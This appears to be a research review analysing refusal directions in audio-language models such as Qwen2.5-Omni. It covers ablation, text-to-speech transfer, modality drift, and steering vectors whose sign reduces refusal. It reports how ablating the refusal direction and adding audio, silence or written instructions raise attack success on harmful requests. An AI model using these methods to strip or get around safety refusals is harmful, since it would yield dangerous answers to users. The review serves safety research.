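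$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Ablation had lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, and the average recovery was 0.95, compared with 0.00 for a random coordinate. The high recovery is partly expected because, at the last position, the procedure restores exactly what ablation removed, apart from the rescaling. But it does show that the rescaling did not lower the margin. The margin also recovered even though the other positions received the last position's value, so restoring their own values is not necessary for recovery.

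### What the projector result leaves open

Foo and Lee found that refusal depends on the audio pathway, despite the tiny effect at the projector. Replacing the encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 on a sample of 16 clips, because the model gets the speaker's request from the audio.

Both results make sense if the front end passes on the words and the backbone identifies that together they form a harmful request. A single 40-millisecond audio vector covers less than most syllables, and a question about killing something could concern a computer process or a person, depending on later words. The vectors could therefore carry all the information the backbone needs without any single direction representing harm. This is an inference, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Averaging the vectors within a clip discards their order, so the test would miss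 a harm signal that depended on position. It would also miss one that no small set of directions could capture. Removing even 16 directions together had at most 2% of the effect seen at layer 16.

Ablating a direction inside the encoder also left the margin unchanged, but this is very weak evidence because only 2–3% of the removed component would have remained after the encoder's final normalisation and pooling anyway.

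Removing all the sound lowered the margin less than removing one direction in the backbone. If the 16 clips started near the average of 6.85, the model still leaned towards refusal without any audio, possibly because "I" is on the list of refusal openers. A model about to say that it heard no question would then score as refusing.

The layer results need similar caution. They show where the margin depends on the direction, but the refusal may be computed in earlier layers. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. Later layers may be rebuilding what a single early ablation removes, but this test can't confirm that because the range includes layer 15, which has a large effect on its own.

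### Using a direction fitted on text

The best evidence that speech and text share a refusal direction comes from applying a direction fitted on one to the other. Foo and Lee gave the same requests to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as typed text, bypassing the speech front end, and fitted a text direction at layer 16. Its cosine similarity with the speech-fitted direction was only 0.76, but it had 99% of that direction's effect on speech. In the reverse test, the speech-fitted direction had 73% of the text-fitted direction's effect on text.

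A cosine of 0.76 means that the directions are about 40 degrees apart, so the figure of 0.99 needs some explanation. A simplified linear model helps. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the gradient of the margin, which describes how fast the margin rises as the activation moves in each direction. Ablating $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ then changes the margin by roughly

$$\Delta G \approx -(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}}).$$

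The effect depends on how large the component is in the activation and how strongly the margin responds to it. If harmful speech differs from harmless speech exactly along the speech-fitted direction, only 0.76 of that difference lies along the text-fitted direction. For the two effects to match, the margin must then respond about 1.3 times as strongly to the text-fitted direction. This could happen if the speech-fitted direction also captured differences irrelevant to refusal, such as the intonation of the templated sentences.

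The same model predicts that the speech-fitted direction has 0.58 times the text-fitted direction's effect on text. The measured value was 0.73, so the model correctly predicts an asymmetry but overestimates its size. One reason may be that ablation removes the whole projection, including the part that harmful and harmless requests share.

Since every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, the transfer might depend on shared vocabulary. Foo and Lee therefore had a language model paraphrase some of the harmful requests. They kept only paraphrases that scored at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the intent in a separate check and had less than 30% of the words in either version in common with the original. This left 47 clips. A direction fitted on the other 541 pairs had 0.75 times as much effect on these clips as on the original readings of the same requests (confidence interval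 0.65 to 0.84). Random directions had almost no effect. Most of the effect therefore remained after the wording changed, though shared wording may account for some of it.

These tests don't settle whether Qwen2.5-Omni inherited the refusal direction from the original Qwen2.5 text model. The direction was fitted on text, but in Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone, which Alibaba had already retrained on audio, images and video. The transfer shows that speech and text share a direction in the finished model, but audio training might have created or moved it. A more direct test would fit the direction in the original text model and ablate it while Qwen2.5-Omni processes speech.

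### The same pattern in other models

Foo and Lee repeated the ablation in four more models. The table shows how often each model refused harmful speech, its average margin in a separate run, and the change in margin when they ablated the direction at the listed layer.

| Model | Backbone | Refusal rate | Margin before ablation | Layer | $\Delta G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5, 28 layers | 1.00 | 6.85 | 16 | −7.10 |
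| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5, 28 layers | 0.68 | 2.97 | 20 | −4.22 |
| Voxtral Mini | Ministral, 30 layers | 0.60 | 4.08 | 18 | −5.56 |
| Ultravox | Llama 3.1, 32 layers | 0.83 | 13.12 | 20 | −7.69 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Llama 3.1, 32 layers | 0.87 | 8.18 | 20 | −6.03 |

The listed layers all lie between 57% and 71% of the way through the backbone. Ablation at the audio's entry point to the backbone again had little effect. It changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5-Audio, and raised it by 0.40 in Ultravox, a small move towards refusal.

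The evidence is weaker for Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral. Neither met the standard the researchers set in advance of refusing at least 70% of harmful speech and answering at least 80% of harmless speech. For Audio Flamingo 3, they also fitted and tested the direction on the same 41 refused prompts, so its −4.22 isn't comparable with the other figures. A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost nothing, and they excluded it before looking for a direction. The experiment therefore covers only models that still refused some spoken requests, and doesn't show why LLaMA-Omni rarely did.

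Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio are especially informative about inheritance because their Llama backbones stayed frozen. The backbones must therefore have learned any response to a refusal signal before they received audio. Ultravox provides clearer evidence because it has no written transcript to trigger the refusal. However, neither model was tested for transfer from text to speech, and ablation turned only 10% of Ultravox's refusals into harmful answers.

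### Why one model has cosines of 0.974 and 0.76

Wang, Li and colleagues compared refusal vectors for text and speech in Qwen2.5-Omni and found a much closer match. They computed each vector as the difference in mean activations between the 520 harmful AdvBench instructions and 500 harmless queries. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.974, an angle of about 13 degrees, and the speech vector was 1.007 times as long as the text vector. Along the text direction, the gap between harmful and harmless speech was therefore 98% as large as the gap in text (0.974 × 1.007).

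The researchers also presented the requests as images and videos of black text on a white background. The image vector had a cosine of 0.941 with the text vector and was 0.948 times as long. For the video vector, the cosine was 0.896 and the relative length was 0.853. By these measures, speech was closer to typed text than images or videos of the same words were. Requests that split their content between media matched much less closely.

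A difference between averages can hide a shift that affects harmful and harmless speech equally. Wang, Li and colleagues also placed individual requests on a scale set by the text averages,

$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{\big(\mathbf{h}_\ell(x) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\text{safe}}\big)^\top \mathbf{v}_{\text{text}}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{text}} \rVert^2},$$

where the average harmless written request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Harmful requests in a single medium, including speech, stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. This suggests that speech reaches nearly the same strength as text along the refusal direction, at least in this model and with these requests. It says nothing by itself about causation.

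Neither paper explains why the two cosines differ, but the choice of harmless requests is a likely reason. Foo and Lee matched theirs to the harmful ones by subject, while Wang, Li and colleagues collected theirs separately. If the separately collected requests were mostly about unrelated subjects, the text and speech vectors would both include the difference in subject, which is the same in text and speech.

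A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length $s$ and a part of length $m$ that is specific to text or speech, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.76 requires $m$ to be 0.56 times $s$, and a cosine of 0.974 requires it to be 0.16 times $s$. If the specific parts were equally long in both studies, the shared part would have to be about 3.4 times longer in the second. A difference in subject could plausibly add that much, but nobody has measured it. Foo and Lee's harmless requests also came from templates, so they differed in phrasing from the harmful ones in both text and speech, which should have raised the cosine.

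Other differences between the studies may also matter. Foo and Lee measured their cosine at layer 16, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues do not specify the layer. The studies also used different voices, and Foo and Lee's main split left only 350 pairs for fitting. Smaller samples give noisier directions. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a lower average cosine, 0.35, between a text refusal direction and the shift caused by adding an image. It similarly attributes the lower value partly to features specific to each comparison and partly to noise from fitting on a few hundred prompts. Fitting text and speech directions with both sets of harmless requests, at the same layer and with the same voice, would show which explanation is right for Qwen2.5-Omni.

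Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found a shared direction, though they fitted it differently. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, they compared written harmful requests that models refused with ones the models answered, and used no harmless requests. The resulting direction still broadly separated refusals from harmful answers when requests included audio or images, but the separation weakened as the inputs moved further from text.

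### Refusal across languages and in images

Translation, like speech, changes a request's form but keeps its meaning, so results across languages offer a useful comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They fitted a refusal direction on the English versions and ablated it while chat models processed each language. The models answered far more harmful requests in every language, including those with different scripts. Ablating a direction fitted on German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had refused reliably.

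The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel, yet the models refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The researchers found that harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English, as measured by the silhouette score, which is 1 when two groups are fully separate and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups.

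The score doesn't fully explain refusal, since Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32) but had far worse refusal. Still, the comparison shows that behaviour can differ greatly even when the direction is shared.

The refusal direction's transfer across languages is weaker evidence for transfer to speech than it first appears. The backbone learns many languages from text before its safety training, so it may already represent their meanings in a common way. Speech usually comes later, through a projector that another round of training has to align with the backbone.

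Images are a closer comparison to speech, because they also reach the model through an added encoder and projector. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) fitted refusal directions on text and used them to steer three vision-language models as they captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, steering made the models refuse more of the unsafe images. But both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto the text direction, apparently just because they were images. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images made the difference between safe and unsafe images much clearer.

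Harmful speech could likewise have a high projection partly because it is speech. The three models that passed Foo and Lee's standard answered at least 80% of harmless speech, so any such shift was too small to make them refuse speech in general. Comparing projections for harmless and harmful speech on the same scale would test this more directly.

### Clean voices and a possible internal transcript

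All the speech in these experiments was synthetic, including the three additional voices with which Foo and Lee found the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector. Clear synthetic speech may be unusually easy for the backbone to treat like text. In Billa's comparison of speech models with cascades, background chatter as loud as the speaker cut the speech models' accuracy by 3.9 to 12.7 points on two text-based tasks, while a cascade lost at most 4.2 points on any task of this type. None of these tasks involved refusal, but noise that makes the words harder to recover could also weaken a refusal signal that depends on them.

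The transfer and geometry measurements also come only from Qwen2.5-Omni, which may be a favourable case. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that audio and text occupy overlapping regions of that model's input space, whereas Audio Flamingo 3 maps audio to a region far from text. If so, the cosine of 0.974 and the transfer of 0.99 might not hold in Audio Flamingo 3, even though the two models have closely related backbones.

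Speech may activate the refusal direction because the model first reconstructs the words. Billa decoded transcript words from the later layers of speech models, which supports this explanation. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found similar traces of the spoken words in models trained to predict the next token in mixtures of text and speech, with no instruction to transcribe. In one model based on Llama 3.2, a linear probe on the activations had the correct word among its ten best guesses for over 80% of the spoken words.

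If the model internally transcribes speech, that would support the idea that refusal comes from text, since the backbone would be refusing the transcribed words. It would also make the carry-over narrower, because a refusal signal that depends on a transcript would fail when the transcript is wrong, or when the harm lies in the speaker's tone or surroundings instead of the words. The paraphrase test can't rule out an internal transcript, because a model can transcribe a paraphrase as easily as the original sentence. Measuring projections onto the text-fitted direction and the accuracy of the decoded words on the same recordings, with human speakers and some background noise, would show how closely the refusal signal follows transcription accuracy.

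## The view that audio weakens or displaces the text refusal signal

The refusal direction learned from text could also apply to speech but work less reliably there. It helps only if the requests a model should refuse end up far enough along it, and audio or images may push activations into a region where this no longer happens reliably. Guo and colleagues agree that other media share the direction found in text, but argue that it works less well when those media are present. They call this failure safety geometry collapse and argue that it explains many unsafe answers from models that accept text, images and sound.

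### A refusal direction and a drift vector

Guo and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni. They fitted the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}$ with the difference-of-means formula given earlier, where $A$ is the set of harmful written AdvBench requests that the model refused and $B$ is the set it answered. The set $B$ may have been small, which would make its average noisy. Wang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni refused about 97% of written AdvBench requests, which would leave roughly 16 of the 520 in $B$, though the three models here may have answered more.

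The second vector describes modality drift. Omni-SafetyBench presents 972 harmful instructions in 24 formats that combine text, images, audio and video. Guo and colleagues took 472 of the instructions and paired each written request $x_t$ with its versions $x_o$ in other formats. Over the set of pairs $\mathcal{P}$, the average displacement is

$$\mathbf{g}_{\text{raw}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x_t, x_o) \in \mathcal{P}} \big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x_o) - \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x_t)\big).$$

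They then removed the part that lies along the refusal direction, so that the remaining drift vector $\mathbf{g}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{g}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{g}_{\text{raw}}^{(\ell)} - \frac{\mathbf{g}_{\text{raw}}^{(\ell)\top}\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction was (3, 4), a written request gave the activation (4, 5), and one spoken version of it gave (6, 1). The raw drift from the written to the spoken activation is (2, −4). Its component along the refusal direction is −2, which is the drop in projection from 6.4 to 4.4. Removing that component leaves the drift vector $\mathbf{g}$ = (3.2, −2.4), a movement of 4 units perpendicular to the refusal direction. The drift vector therefore omits any direct weakening of the refusal signal, and it can matter only if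 the model's later computation depends on it.

### Separation at different amounts of drift

Every request now has two coordinates, its refusal projection $\phi_r = \mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{r}$ and its drift $\phi_g = \mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{g}$. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the refusal projection still distinguishes refused requests from answered ones when drift is large. They selected the harmful requests whose drift fell within a narrow window and computed the silhouette score of their refusal projections. For request $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the other requests with the same outcome and $b_i$ its average distance from those with the opposite outcome. The score is the average over the $n$ requests in the window:

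$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

Suppose two refused requests project to 6.4 and 6.0 and two answered ones to 1.4 and 1.0, which gives a silhouette score of 0.92. If the refused pair moves to 4.4 and 4.0 and the answered pair to 3.4 and 3.0, the score falls to 0.58. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, so the silhouette score can fall as the gap narrows even when the AUROC doesn't change.

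As the window moved towards larger drift, separability fell and the attack success rate rose in all three models. The researchers chose a different layer and window width for each model, and for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B they used layer 35 of 36, where the activation should already reflect the coming answer quite closely.

The attack success rates for each medium help interpret this trend. Guo and colleagues measured these rates on separate requests and counted only answers that showed the model had understood the request.

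| Model, without intervention | Images (average) | Video | Audio | Audio with text | All media types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 43.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 35.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.8 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 | 12.6 |

Image requests had the highest attack success rates, and in the researchers' plot for MiniCPM-o, requests given only as images also drifted furthest. Guo and colleagues observed that each medium has its own typical range of drift, largely regardless of whether the model refuses the request, so differences in drift mostly reflect differences in medium. The link between drift and attack success may show only that these models refuse image requests less often than other requests, for whatever reason. It would be more convincing if, among spoken requests alone, those with more drift were also more likely to get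 a harmful answer.

The table also has no column for text. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B often answered the spoken requests, with an attack success rate of 56.6%, but the table doesn't show whether it would have refused the same requests as text.

Guo and colleagues checked whether different formats share the refusal direction by fitting a separate direction for each format and comparing them. The cosine similarities between these directions were high over the later layers (the last 12 or 16, depending on the model) and highest at the final layer. Some agreement at the final layer is expected regardless of what happens in earlier layers, because a model about to write "I'm sorry" must favour the same words in every format. Agreement in the middle layers, where refusal first forms, would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

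### Subtracting drift without adding refusal

Guo and colleagues tested causation by subtracting some of the drift vector from the activations,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \lambda\mathbf{g},$$

at every layer while the model read the request, and stopping before it began to write. As the strength $\lambda$ increased, attack success generally fell in all three models. When they subtracted drift from Qwen3-Omni's activations for requests that combined several media, refused and answered requests also became easier to distinguish along the refusal direction. Small values of $\lambda$ sometimes improved accuracy on harmless tasks, while large ones reduced it, probably because the drift vector also carries information the model needs to interpret images and sound.

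This is a more informative test than adding the refusal direction, which can make a model refuse almost anything. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues added a tenth of the text refusal vector at layers 15 to 17 while the model processed requests that combined text and audio. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 83.7% to 99.9%, but acceptance of harmless ones fell from 98.3% to 41.6%. An increase in refusals after adding the vector is therefore weak evidence of why the model had answered the harmful requests.

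Subtracting $\mathbf{g}$ leaves the refusal projection unchanged at the layer where it happens. In the worked example, removing all of (3.2, −2.4) from the spoken request at (6, 1) gives (2.8, 3.4), which still projects to 4.4. Refusal can increase only if later layers process the altered activation differently. To see whether they do, the researchers subtracted a little drift ($\lambda$ = 0.1) in earlier layers and measured the change in refusal projection further on. With $\mathbf{h}_0$ for the original activation and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ for the one after the earlier subtraction, this change is

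$$S^{(\ell)}(x) = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)}(x)^\top\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} - \mathbf{h}_0^{(\ell)}(x)^\top\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}\rVert}.$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, $S$ grew over the middle and late layers for harmful requests, and it grew more for those the model had originally answered than for those it had refused. It changed only weakly for harmless requests. Guo and colleagues call this self-rectification and interpret it as the model recovering a refusal signal that drift had suppressed.

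The fitted cut-offs make this reading less certain. For audio combined with text, $S$ separated harmful from harmless requests with 91.6% to 99.5% accuracy across the three models. But the cut-offs were all negative, at −6.99 for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, −8.01 for MiniCPM-o and −1.04 for Qwen3-Omni. At least 97% of the harmless requests scored below them, so subtracting drift must have moved nearly all of those requests away from refusal. A harmful request could count as recovering even if its projection fell, as long as the fall was smaller than the cut-off's absolute value. The harmless requests also came from a different dataset, so the two groups may have differed in subject and style as well as harm.

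The causal argument also has a gap. In the linear approximation used earlier, $\mathbf{w}$ is the gradient of the refusal margin, and subtracting drift changes the margin by about $-\lambda\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{g}$. This change is zero only if the margin doesn't respond to $\mathbf{g}$, which is not guaranteed by $\mathbf{g}$ being orthogonal to $\mathbf{r}$. The fitted $\mathbf{r}$ is an estimate of what drives refusal, so $\mathbf{g}$ could contain part of the refusal mechanism that the estimate missed. Subtracting $\mathbf{g}$ would then work much like ordinary refusal steering. Subtracting random vectors of the same length, also orthogonal to $\mathbf{r}$, would show how much of the effect is specific to drift. Foo and Lee used random directions as a control in their ablations, but Guo and colleagues report no such control here.

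### Harmful requests split between text and audio

Wang and colleagues found a weaker signal along the refusal direction when a request combined two media. They used the split AdvBench requests described earlier, in which audio, an image or a video supplies the item missing from the typed sentence. They split harmless requests in the same way.

The score of the harmful split requests rose to about 0.95 at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Omni, on the scale introduced earlier, where the average harmless written request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. The score then fell sharply and partly recovered to about 0.7, while harmful requests given in a single medium stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Wang and colleagues call the fall "mid-layer dissolution".

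The high score at layer 12 may not have been a refusal signal, although the name suggests that the model had one and lost it. In Foo and Lee's ablations of the same model, the effect on refusal of spoken requests only started to grow around layer 14, so the score may have peaked before the direction had much influence on the answer. The lower score in later layers is more relevant to refusal.

The cosine similarity between activations for split requests and for the original written requests dipped to about 0.80 across layers 5 to 17, then rose to about 0.90 in deeper layers. Although the activations as a whole became more like those for text in the deeper layers, the refusal projection remained well below its text value.

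#### A shorter vector or a different direction

The average difference between harmful and harmless requests can shrink along the text direction because the vector is shorter, because it points elsewhere, or both. If the vector for medium $m$ is $\rho_m$ times as long as the text vector and the angle between them is $\theta_m$, then the share of the text gap that remains is

$$\frac{\mathbf{v}_m^\top\mathbf{v}_{\text{text}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{text}}\rVert^2} = \rho_m\cos\theta_m.$$

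For speech alone, this product is the 98% calculated earlier. The vectors for text combined with audio, images or video had cosines of 0.73 to 0.86 with the text vector and were 0.45 to 0.72 times as long, so their products must lie between 0.45 × 0.73 = 0.33 and 0.72 × 0.86 = 0.62. Combining text with audio therefore leaves between about 33% and 62% of the gap between harmful and harmless written requests, measured along the text vector.

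Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variance in this quantity to length and 9.8% to direction. They call the method log-linear, which makes sense because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log\rho_m + \log\cos\theta_m$. However, the formulas in their appendix add the variance of activation lengths to the variance of cosines. These have different units, so the shares would depend on the scale of the activations.

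A rough calculation from the published ranges supports the logarithmic version. Across the single and combined media, the longest vector is about 2.2 times as long as the shortest, and the largest cosine is about 1.3 times the smallest. When the logarithms of these ratios are squared and added, length accounts for about 89% of the total. So length probably does vary more than direction, but this comparison covers only a few media and doesn't explain why the vectors for combined media are shorter.

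A shorter average vector also doesn't mean that the signal is weaker in every request. If a model recognised the harm in 60% of split requests, with a full-strength signal, and missed it in the rest, the average gap would shrink to 60% of its text value. Scores for individual requests would show this, because they would form two groups instead of clustering around 0.6.

#### What a shifted baseline would change

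The score of 0.7 uses written harmless requests as its zero point, so it doesn't show where harmless requests in the same mixed format fall. The table gives three possible cases on the same scale, followed by an estimate from the published numbers.

| Requests | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, if only the baseline shifts | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
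| Mixed, if only the gap shrinks | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mixed, estimated from Wang and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

If the baseline alone had shifted, the model would distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before, and adding a constant 0.3 to every mixed request would restore the text values. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, adding a constant would also move harmless requests towards refusal.

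The last row subtracts the remaining gap, 0.33 to 0.62, from the harmful score of 0.7. This assumes that both figures describe the same layers, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. If they do, harmless mixed requests are closer to refusal than harmless written ones, and the model has lost more of its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests than a score of 0.7 suggests. Safe images also shifted toward refusal in D'Incà and colleagues' experiment. Any such shift in Qwen2.5-Omni was too small to trigger refusal often, since the model accepted nearly all harmless requests that combined text and audio.

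Wang and colleagues concede that splitting a request between two media may confuse the model, but they argue that attackers would exploit the need to combine the parts. That is a good reason to test split requests, though it does not show that audio caused the weaker signal. They suggest comparing split requests with redundant ones, in which each medium contains the whole request. If the signal stayed weak even when the text contained the whole request, mixing media would be a more likely cause than splitting the request.

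### Silence and noise beside a written request

An experiment in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that comparison. It gave four open models 350 harmful written questions, each accompanied by 2 to 14 seconds of silence or one of two kinds of random noise. Because the models received the full request as text, poor speech recognition cannot explain any change in their answers.

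The researchers made five attempts at each question and counted the question as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. With text alone, Qwen-Audio's success rate was 19.7%, and adding audio changed it by up to 32.58 percentage points. The rate for its successor, Qwen2-Audio, varied less, from roughly 18% to 32%. Silence affected both models, and noise affected all four models.

Results from the other two models, SALMONN-7B and SALMONN-13B, are weaker evidence about refusal. Their backbone, Vicuna, had no safety training, and the answers counted as safe were often irrelevant to the question. A change in their attack success rate may therefore reflect how well they followed the question rather than any change in a refusal signal.

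Yang and colleagues also plotted the models' last-layer activations with t-SNE, which reduces them to a two-dimensional map. Adding audio to the written requests moved their activations to a new region of the map. When the audio was silent, SALMONN's activations moved gradually as the clip got longer, while the Qwen models' activations jumped. The researchers argue that safety training has unpredictable effects in these new regions.

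This is consistent with drift, but t-SNE is designed to preserve which points are close neighbours, so distances and directions on the map can be misleading. The plots cannot show whether the requests moved along the refusal direction, at right angles to it, or far enough to matter. Projecting the same activations onto a refusal direction fitted on text would test this directly.

The results still show that merely adding audio can change how a model responds to a harmful written request. One possible reason is that the model learned during audio training to treat any prompt with a sound clip as a listening task, in which it describes or answers whatever it receives. Treating the request this way could weaken the refusal signal.

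### Speech alone compared with mixed requests

The evidence for a weakened signal is much stronger for requests that combine media than for plain speech. Wang and colleagues' vectors for plain speech show almost no weakening, though that result comes from clear synthetic speech in one model. Guo and colleagues studied a smaller version of the same model with different requests, but they do not report a drift vector for speech alone, so we can't tell from their experiment whether speech weakens the signal there.

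Pooling the media makes this a serious problem. Suppose image requests drift by 5 units in one direction and spoken requests drift by 1 unit at right angles to it. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, the average drift is (2.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the speech drift. Subtracting a fifth of this average from a spoken request removes a tenth of its drift but also moves it half a unit along the image axis, leaving it slightly further from its written version.

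Guo and colleagues acknowledge that drift may differ between media and that a separate vector for each might work better. The strengths they chose for their adaptive defence, ReGap, also suggest that the pooled vector suits audio poorly. When a request combining audio and text appears harmful to the model, ReGap subtracts 0.20 of the vector for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen3-Omni, but nothing for MiniCPM-o.

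Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio allow a more direct comparison of speech with mixed input. In some tests, they added a written prompt asking the model to generate detailed steps for the question in the audio. In the text version, the prompt included the written question and described it as the audio content. The table gives attack success rates.

| Input to Qwen2-Audio | Per attempt (%) | At least one success in five attempts (%) |
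|---|---|---|
| Written question alone | 6.59 | 20.95 |
| Written question in the prompt | 10.93 | 28.48 |
| Spoken question alone | 10.06 | 25.43 |
| Spoken question with the written prompt | 28.11 | 56.67 |

Speech raised the rate per attempt over text by 3.5 points without the prompt asking for detailed steps, and by 17.2 points with it. Adding the prompt raised the rate by only 4.3 points for written questions but by 18.1 points for spoken ones. Most of this model's apparent weakness to speech therefore appears only when a written instruction accompanies the recording.

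This agrees with the pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni, but here the recording contained the whole question, so splitting the question cannot be the reason. The written instruction was ordinary text and harmless on its own. It may have had more influence than the recording on whether Qwen2-Audio refused, or the combination may have weakened the refusal signal from the spoken question. Measuring refusal projections for all four inputs would help distinguish these explanations, since only the second predicts a lower projection when the written instruction is added to the spoken question than when it is added to the written one.

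## The view that speech is organised too differently for a shared safety direction

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim than Guo and colleagues do. It argues that audio-language models organise harmful and safe speech so differently from harmful and safe text that activations on speech can't supply a usable direction for safety steering. Its evidence is that two steering vectors fitted on speech made models answer harmful requests more often, and that spoken harmful and safe requests look far apart from the earliest layers onward.

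Lin and colleagues don't deny that a refusal signal from text can act on speech, since their own defence steers the model with a vector derived from a written refusal and reduces harmful answers to spoken requests.

### Two steering vectors fitted on speech

Lin and colleagues started with 350 harmful questions from FigStep, a safety test for models that accept images. A language model rewrote each one as a harmless question with similar wording. A question about making a fake bank statement, for example, became one about obtaining an official statement. A speech synthesiser read both versions aloud. Every recording came with the same typed instruction to answer the spoken question with detailed steps. The researchers used 100 pairs to fit the vectors and the other 250, called Figstep-audio, for testing.

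They recorded the activation at the last token position in each layer and computed two differences between averages. The first compares safe with harmful speech, and the second uses only harmful speech and compares requests the model refused with those it complied with:

$$\mathbf{v}_1^{(\ell)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}^{(\ell)}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_2^{(\ell)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{complied}}^{(\ell)}.$$

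While the model generated its answer, they added a tenth of one vector to its activations, layer by layer ($\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 0.1\,\mathbf{v}$). The table gives the attack success rates on Figstep-audio.

| Model | No steering (%) | Safe minus harmful (%) | Refused minus complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.60 | 84.00 | 90.80 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.60 | 72.40 | 30.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
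| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, before instruction tuning | 62.80 | 45.60 | 46.40 |

With 250 requests, each rate has a standard error of at most about 3.2 percentage points, so the large increases can't be due to chance. The models also still worked under steering. On a general test of audio understanding, Qwen2-Audio scored 7.43 out of 10 without steering and 7.32 and 7.44 with the two vectors.

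Lin and colleagues conclude that both vectors "degenerate into noisy perturbations" in speech. But the first vector raised attack success in all five instruction-tuned models, which suggests that it pushed them systematically towards answering rather than just adding noise. The vector's sign could explain this effect.

### The sign of the first vector

Arditi and colleagues, Foo and Lee, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) all subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting vector pushes a model towards refusal, and Foo and Lee found this even with a vector fitted on speech. Lin and colleagues reverse the order for their first vector, subtracting the harmful average from the safe one, so adding it amounts to subtracting the usual refusal direction.

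In the earlier two-dimensional example, the usual direction was (3, 4), so the first vector would be (−3, −4). Adding a tenth of it to the harmful request at (4, 5) gives (3.7, 4.6), and the refusal projection falls from 6.4 to 5.9. Even a small addition can matter because later layers carry forward what earlier ones add. In Wang and colleagues' steering test, adding a tenth of the text refusal vector at just three layers caused widespread over-refusal.

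The first vector is meant to move a harmful request towards the region of safe ones, but a model should be less likely to refuse a harmful request that it represents as safe.

If this explanation is right, the vector should also reduce refusals of harmless requests. Lin and colleagues report a balanced score that allows a rough check. With $R$ for the refusal rate,

$$\text{balanced score} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{2}.$$

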